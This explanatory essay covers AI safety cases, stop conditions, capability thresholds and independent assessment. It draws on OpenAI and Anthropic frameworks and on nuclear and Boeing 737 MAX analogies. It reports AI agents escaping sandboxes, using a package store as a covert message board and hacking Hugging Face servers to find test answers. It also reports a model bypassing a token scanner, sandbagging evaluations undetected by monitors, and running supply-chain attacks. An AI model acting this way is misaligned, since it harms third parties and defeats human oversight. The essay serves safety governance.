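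The fullest account of OpenAI's approval process for training runs is Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A second team member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research lead or vice-president, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every affected run.

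A required dissent helps protect against the confirmation bias that worried Leveson, but its writer is still a colleague of the people whose work is under review, and the veto holders all work for the same company. Mowshowitz would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one level of management.

The guidelines are mainly a list of measures and procedures. They would support a safety case if a developer also stated how much risk it would accept and explained why the measures, taken together, keep the risk below that level. They also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and leave out the use and release of the finished model. OpenAI had gone somewhat further by November 2026. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety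 review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before outside release. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows less about how the model behaves, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. A safety case for release would therefore need different evidence from one for training.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, which describe its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause serious harm and the safeguards in place, and give an overall judgment of the risk. A Risk Report is closer to an argument than OpenAI's guidelines are, because it contains a conclusion about particular models and the reasons for it. It does not have to follow a notation such as CAE, so readers may have to work out from the prose which conclusions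 depend on a particular test.

Google DeepMind conducts a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, its version of capability thresholds. Since 2025 it has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. The review is meant to show that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level, which requires an argument. Outsiders mostly see test results and a summary of the safeguards, which amount to a report of measures rather than an argument. DeepMind's researchers have separately published more explicit arguments, including the safety case from which Barrett and colleagues borrowed a warrant for their robot company.

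### The critique from York

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticised how AI researchers had borrowed the safety case. Their main complaint is that these safety cases start too late, with tests of a finished model. They would also want to know, for example, whether the developer considered the danger of a design that performs better but reasons in a way people cannot read.

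They also object to dividing the work into separate documents, such as a safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because a choice at one stage can create a hazard at another. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they call for an argument during training, but a case that covers only reinforcement learning still leaves out the other stages.

Other complaints concern particular borrowings. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggested that arguments could eventually become fixed standards, which Feakins and colleagues think would defeat the purpose of a flexible method. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues also recommended reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were designed to replace safety cases anyway. This history is a weak objection to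 reviewing the two together, because a risk case can serve the same purpose as a counter-case.

A safety case should be the written result of risk management that continues from a model's design to its retirement. The developer identifies hazards, removes those it can, and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. It records each hazard in a log. A named risk owner then accepts the residual risk or pays for further work.

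Feakins and colleagues apply this to the risk that a model will help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model gains this ability partly from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every dangerous passage. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse such requests, and adds a further safeguard because some requests will still get through. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

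This record would make it easier to see who accepted which risk and why, but it would not solve the technical problems. Clymer and colleagues say it is an open question how well filtering training data works, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses. They also report that researchers have bypassed current methods for erasing knowledge from a trained model. Even if the developer considers safety from the beginning, it may still have to rely on safeguards after release.

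Residual risk can also be large. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate just under 1% applied to each task, an agent could scheme nearly 10,000 times over a million tasks. Before accepting the residual risk, the risk owner would need to know what the agent could damage in those tasks.

Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of the end of humanity would seem to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would outweigh everything else. They suggest that the ALARP test would help, because it excuses developers from reducing a risk when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it slightly less likely, and no cost could be disproportionate. The developer would have to give the harm a finite value or set a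 separate limit on its probability.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their method with a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal, the diagram covers two hazardous events: the weapons risk, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. It sets out controls for each event during development, at release and afterwards. Two events are enough for an illustration, but a real case would also have to claim that no other event could lead to catastrophe, and the method does not provide evidence for that claim.

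OpenAI's guidelines also ask for a complete account of residual risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes "I continue to worry about the enumeration pattern", but does not explain why. The worry is reasonable, because a list contains only the risks somebody has thought of, and a team that has dealt with every item may stop looking. Goemans and colleagues, who rely on lists of risk models themselves, suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for AI safety cases. Mowshowitz thinks the full set of guidelines would still be far better than current practice, though not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

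He also wants OpenAI to count any harmful attempt by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. That would help with unlisted hazards, because a blocked attempt can reveal a method nobody had considered. Airlines and nuclear operators investigate near misses for the same reason.

OpenAI attributes the gap between AI and older industries to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Further training can give a model abilities that nobody planned, whereas an airliner's brakes do not gain a new function when they are made bigger. A list of hazards that was complete for one model may therefore be incomplete for the next, which is a good reason to distrust precise failure rates and to rewrite the list for each model. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of the numerical methods from older industries to be hard to apply to AI. But unplanned abilities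 are a poor reason to omit a hazard log, a named risk owner or an explanation of why the safeguards are enough, because none of these requires a failure rate.

Some safeguards also depend less on knowing what a model can do. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which should limit the harm from unexpected abilities as well as known ones. This works only while the model cannot break out, and its ability to break out can also improve unexpectedly. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models try to escape and reach the internet. If they fail, the containment is strong enough for those models, but OpenAI has to repeat the test with the next model.

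## Stating in advance what would count as failure for an AI model

If a model escapes from a containment test, its developer can fix the vulnerability and continue, stop using the model, or argue that the escape did not matter. By then, everyone involved knows the consequences of each choice, and the least disruptive one may look more reasonable than it did before the escape. Declaring beforehand what would count as failure makes a bad result harder to explain away.

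A developer can declare in advance a harmful state that the system might reach, which aviation engineers call a failure condition. For an AI agent, one failure condition might be that it has broken into another company's servers. The developer can also declare a stop condition, which is a finding that would overturn the safety case. When the case relies on a monitor to catch break-ins, the developer might commit to restricting the agent if the monitor misses more than one in 20 of the attempts that testers plant. Missing one in five would not itself hurt anyone, but the developer could no longer claim that the monitor would catch a real attack.

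A developer that lists only harmful states has to wait for one of them to happen before it stops. Stop conditions can take effect earlier, but they are easy to waive if the developer hasn't also listed the harmful states they are meant to prevent. Nuclear operators have both, and must shut down a reactor if a generator goes unrepaired, long before the core is in danger.

Capability thresholds also work as stop conditions. A model that crosses one has not necessarily caused harm and may still be safe to release, but its safety case can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability.

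### What a usable stop condition contains

A stop condition has to settle six things, shown here for an imaginary coding agent:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What the developer counts | Break-in attempts that the monitor misses |
| Test setting | Which model, tools and conditions | The released version with customers' tools; testers who did not build the monitor plant 400 attempts a week |
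| Limit | Which result is bad enough | More than 20 misses |
| Decision-maker | Who declares the limit passed, and who can lift the restriction | The head of security declares it; only the board's safety committee can lift it |
| Consequence | What stops | The agent loses internet access for every customer |
| Deadline | How fast | Within an hour of the result |

A developer that leaves the test setting open can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. If a faulty monitor has a 20% chance of passing any one test, its chance of passing at least one test in five is:

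1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The condition should also specify what happens when the result is unclear. The cautious rule is to treat a threshold as crossed until the evidence shows otherwise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic followed this rule with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not show that the model was too weak to help novices build biological weapons, so it switched on stronger protections without having established that the model needed them.

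### What developers have declared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three domains. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat.

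| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
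| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs these safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

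Of the six parts of a stop condition, the framework is clear about who decides and what follows. It is weaker on the limit, because the scores OpenAI sets in advance only suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, and the final finding is a judgement based on all the evidence. The framework also has no deadlines. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

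Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ties stronger safeguards to thresholds such as the ability to substantially help someone obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, or to dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic had also agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company toned down that language in February 2026.

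These company policies are voluntary. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law. The framework describes OpenAI's duty to write down why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

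The duty comes close to requiring stop conditions, but a developer could meet it with a condition as loose as OpenAI's "a major advance in jailbreaking", which has no measure, limit or deadline for action. Outsiders can hold a developer to its conditions only if they can see them.

The two OpenAI frameworks also set very different thresholds for severe harm. The legal framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It adds risk levels for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, but has none yet for harmful manipulation. Its top tier for cyber attacks repeats the other framework's Critical definition almost word for word.

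### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the trouble began two months earlier, in May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and started using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access at about that time.

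On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

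The agents were looking for the answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July, they used previously unknown flaws, along with passwords and keys that users had left exposed, to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. One agent held back because it considered the attack unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

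This would have been an easy case for a stop condition, because it is clear whether an agent has reached the internet from a test that forbids it, and one instance is enough. OpenAI staff had seen this happen more than six weeks before the break-in. A rule that suspended such tests until somebody had explained the access would probably have prevented the attack. Instead, on 27 June, the staff on call had to judge whether the activity was serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals, and OpenAI agrees that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

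OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. When it later applied its current monitors to the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The incident also raised a question about the Critical threshold, because what the agents did looks a lot like the Critical definition. Without a human directing them, they had invented a chain of attacks on two companies' systems, using flaws that nobody knew about. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI deactivated it. OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident under its framework, but the first model it publicly rated Critical was a different one.

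### From suspicion to release in 27 days

That model was Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

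OpenAI introduced a rule that comes close to a complete stop condition. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under such a rule, the staff on call on 27 June could have kept the run going only by proving that the agents' behaviour was harmless. The rule still depends on people to carry it out, although OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger fully automatic shutdowns.

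On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

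In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had further safeguards in addition to those refusals. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first suspecting that it was Critical.

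Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads it. Work on Astra never stopped completely, but the promise applied only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI could argue that it did so on the day it raised the alarm. The framework never defined such a standard, so OpenAI was free to write one when it needed it. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but eleven days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, it still described that update as future work.

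The threshold did make a difference. OpenAI delayed a valuable product, paused expensive training runs and published its reasons, though no law then required it to. The Hugging Face incident was also pushing it to act, so the threshold was not the only cause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

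Later tests mostly supported the Critical rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical run by the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

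The models received only a goal and worked out new techniques for reaching it, which closely matches the second half of the Critical definition. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ways the conditions favoured the models: nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' security features was off, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but none of the elite ones.

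None of this tests the decision to release Astra, because that decision depended on the claim that the model's safeguards work, and AISI had switched them off.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

The dispute about Anthropic concerns its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared that estimate with the Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

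Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. About six weeks earlier, it had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's published account of the model's tests. In a later system card, it estimated about 1.7 times. Anthropic therefore agrees that research has sped up a lot, but whether the speedup is dramatic enough to count remains an open question.

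More data may not settle whether research speed has crossed a threshold. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so a limit of 2 would fall within that range. If the threshold concerns what the models contribute and not how fast the company moves, the cause of the increase also matters. For example, if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.6 times its old level. A stop condition for research speed would have to specify the period for comparison, the method for separating AI's contribution from other causes, and what to do when the answer is uncertain.

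A declared failure condition would also need a consequence. Anthropic has softened its language on pausing, so a finding that the threshold has been crossed might lead to better safeguards and a report while research continues at the same speed.

### Revising a threshold

Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to last much longer than it did, and a limit based on such a test could be out of date within months. A threshold can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. It also began investigating sandbagging and attempts by models to undermine their safeguards. A promise never to revise a limit would also be dangerous. TEPCO's mistake at Fukushima was to leave its tsunami defences unchanged after new evidence arrived.

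The objection is that the developer revises the limit just as it becomes burdensome. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. Obsolete points out that when Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 protections, the policy no longer contained the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current version did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. That version did not include the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic also stressed that its board must approve changes after consulting an independent trust. But the company's main list of revisions did not mention dropping the promise, and readers had to find the change in a marked-up copy of the policy.

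The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the whole domain from the second. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It also argues that the risk did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and needed a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI.

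OpenAI's framework allows one kind of revision that is easier to defend because its terms are set in advance. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These terms should discourage OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards casually, although it decides for itself whether it has met them.

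Developers could answer much of the objection by agreeing to loosen a threshold only for models that had not yet begun testing. They could still tighten one at any time. They would publish the old and new wording together and explain what the old wording would have required. Anthropic, for example, could still correct a badly written threshold, but could not loosen it for a model that was about to cross it.

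### What 3,000 clean tests show

Many stop conditions take the form "no serious failures in testing", and a clean result sounds more reassuring than it is. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

If users send a million similar requests a day, that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show it. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean tests. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1,600 a day.

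The developer also has to count only independent tests. If it makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 basic ones, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a given prompt, the developer has run only 30 independent tests. The bound on the model's failure rate is then one in ten.

Even the correct bound applies only to requests like those in the tests. Imagine that the developer tests only short tasks, while 1% of real requests start tasks that last all day, and that the agent does something harmful in one long task out of 20. At a million requests a day, the expected number of failures is:

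1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 a day

The developer could run a billion short tests without seeing any of them.

OpenAI met this problem with a model built to work for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that OpenAI's tests had not revealed but that appeared during limited internal use. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one task only on Slack, its internal messaging service. The task's own instructions mentioned the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results there. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

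With test recognition, a clean result can mean even less. If a model recognises every test and behaves well because of it, passing 3,000 tests gives no information about how it behaves the rest of the time. Partial recognition also does damage. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, only the other 300 count:

3 ÷ 300 = 0.01, or 10,000 possible failures a day

The developer won't know which 300 they were, so it can't make this correction in practice.

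Models reason about how people test them. During the Hugging Face incident, agents that already had the right answers read the published code for ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy the one they expected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. These findings show what Astra can do under instruction, and are not evidence that it has hidden its abilities unprompted.

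Two tests of Astra illustrate that a clean result in one setting may be a poor guide to behaviour in another. OpenAI gave its models very hard ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, adds that Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. OpenAI's result may have failed to hold in the second setting because Astra recognised OpenAI's test, or because its training covered that situation and not the other.

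Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Monitors flagged more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often in Astra as in Sol. A large sample of real tasks is better evidence than invented prompts, but this one covers only what OpenAI's staff ask for.

### Safety cases that keep measuring

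Since tests before release can miss so much, a developer also needs to notice when its safety case stops being true. In a dynamic safety case, it connects claims to measurements that it keeps taking after release. When a measurement passes its limit, the developer reopens the claim and everything that depends on it. For the imaginary coding agent, the connections might look like this:

| Claim | Live measurement | What reopens the claim |
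|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches break-in attempts | Planted attempts that it misses each week | More than 20 misses out of 400 |
| The tests resemble real use | Share of tasks longer than any that the developer tested | More than one in 1,000 |
| No simple jailbreak works on most dangerous requests | Jailbreaks that staff find online and try out | One that works |
| Staff can stop a dangerous agent in time | Minutes between an alert and a pause | Any delay over 30 minutes |

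If the monitor misses 35 planted attempts one week, the developer marks the first claim as unsupported. It then traces what else in the argument relied on that claim, such as the decision to give customers' agents access to the internet. The stop condition removes that access within the hour. Staff investigate, repair the monitor, test it again and submit the revised case for approval. OpenAI followed much the same steps by hand with its long-running model. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and restored limited access.

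The limits have to allow for chance. A monitor with a true miss rate of 3% will miss an average of 12 out of 400 attempts a week, and it will miss more than 20 in about one week in 100. If its true miss rate rises to 10%, it will miss about 40, and the developer will almost certainly notice in the first week. A limit of 14 would catch smaller increases, but it would also cut off customers about once a month when the monitor had not got worse, and staff would soon ignore the limit.

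Planted attempts are useful because the developer knows how many there were. The number of flags from real use is harder to interpret, since it falls both when a model behaves better and when it hides more. Astra received fewer flags than Sol, but OpenAI found that Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra's behaviour improved, but the drop in flags alone does not show this.

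Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still learn about new jailbreaks and reported attacks, but it can't count planted attempts on other people's computers.

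## Independent assessment of the case

A developer that writes its own safety case usually also runs the tests behind it and decides whether a result meets a stop condition. Independent assessment gives part of that work to people who did not write the case and do not gain from its approval. Companies use the word "independent" loosely, so it helps to ask five narrower questions about any assessor:

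- Who pays?
- Who appoints the assessor, and who can pick a different one next time?
- What can the assessor see?
- Who decides what the public can read?
- Can a finding stop the release?

Suppose the nursery hires a retired lifeguard to inspect its paddling pool. If the owner can replace her next summer, she has a reason to be lenient. If he shows her only the records of the gate test, she won't find the gap in the fence behind the shed. If her report goes only to him, parents won't learn what she found. And if the pool opens on Monday whatever she writes, her report can at best improve it for next year.

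An assessor can do badly on one of these questions and still be useful. For example, British nuclear operators pay for their regulator but cannot choose a different one.

### Two sets of assessors at a nuclear site

Two groups check an important safety case at a British nuclear site. Engineers who work for the operator but not on the project carry out an independent nuclear safety assessment, in which they challenge the case and record whether they support the proposal. They report to managers who are not responsible for finishing the project on time. The operator must also consult a nuclear safety committee on its most significant proposals. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, its licence requires it to tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and explain why.

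ONR provides the second check. Its inspectors cannot read everything, so they examine a sample, concentrating on the claims that matter most for safety. When a change needs ONR's permission, the operator cannot go ahead until ONR grants it. ONR publishes reports explaining many of these decisions.

Suppose an operator wants new control software for its two emergency generators, and the project team claims that no single fault could stop both. An internal assessor who knows the site might remember that technicians update both generators from the same laptop. An ONR inspector might never learn this without the internal assessment, but if the assessment mentions it, the inspector can withhold permission until the operator deals with the problem.

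The operator employs the internal assessors and also helps fund ONR, which recovers nearly all of its costs from the companies it regulates. The internal assessors are more exposed to pressure, because the operator controls their pay and careers. They make up for this by knowing the plant, and ONR can refuse permission if managers ignore them. The Nimrod's independent adviser had no such regulator to back it, because Britain did not set up the Military Aviation Authority until 2010, after the inquiry.

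### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. American law lets it delegate much of the work, including to the manufacturer's own employees. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, and they reported their findings to the agency. In 2009 it let Boeing run a certification unit instead. Boeing chose the unit's members, and they reported to Boeing managers. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen.

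Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could, and they can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. Airliners also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegates. But delegation depends on the delegates telling the FAA what they know.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and farther forward. When the nose was pointing steeply up, they tended to push it up further. Boeing therefore added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

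In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It needed two signals, a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, and could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the tilt, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later.

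Boeing also removed the g-force requirement, so MCAS now depended on one sensor, a small vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a major failure condition in normal flight and a hazardous one in an extreme manoeuvre. It kept those classes after making MCAS more powerful. If Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on single points of failure would have applied, and MCAS could not have relied on a single vane.

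The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the broken sensor that would make it move. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the shaking control column and the warnings about speed and altitude that airline pilots would face at the same time if the sensor broke.

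Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.

The FAA also had incomplete information about the 2016 change. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots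 of fraud. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators also criticised the repair of the sensor and the way the previous crew had reported the fault. The FAA reminded pilots of the correct procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December, the agency's analysis suggested that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

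The second came on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll of the two accidents to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had. It let the aircraft return in November 2020 with a version of MCAS that compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

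The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the MAX, and some of the delegates acting for it had seen evidence that might have justified a refusal, but that evidence did not reach the officials who needed it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they felt undue pressure, which helps to explain why. The officials were also judging a version of MCAS that Boeing had since changed. An AI assessor could make the same mistake by testing one version of a model and approving another.

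### What Congress changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and they can speak to the agency directly. A manager who interferes with their work can face a penalty. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a new critical feature, it must also check the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

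If these rules had been in force in 2016, Boeing would have had to disclose what MCAS did, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption. The rules could not remove Boeing's influence over its own staff. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that a reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

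### The terms that AI evaluators get

AI evaluators have much less power than the FAA. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no law requires developers to use evaluators, although the EU's AI Act recommends doing so. A company can choose which evaluators to invite and can release the model whatever they find.

Developers often leave evaluators little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days before the model's release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, such an assessment often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates models, told NPR that outsiders commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice. Such terms don't show whether a company wants a thorough assessment or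 only a quick endorsement.

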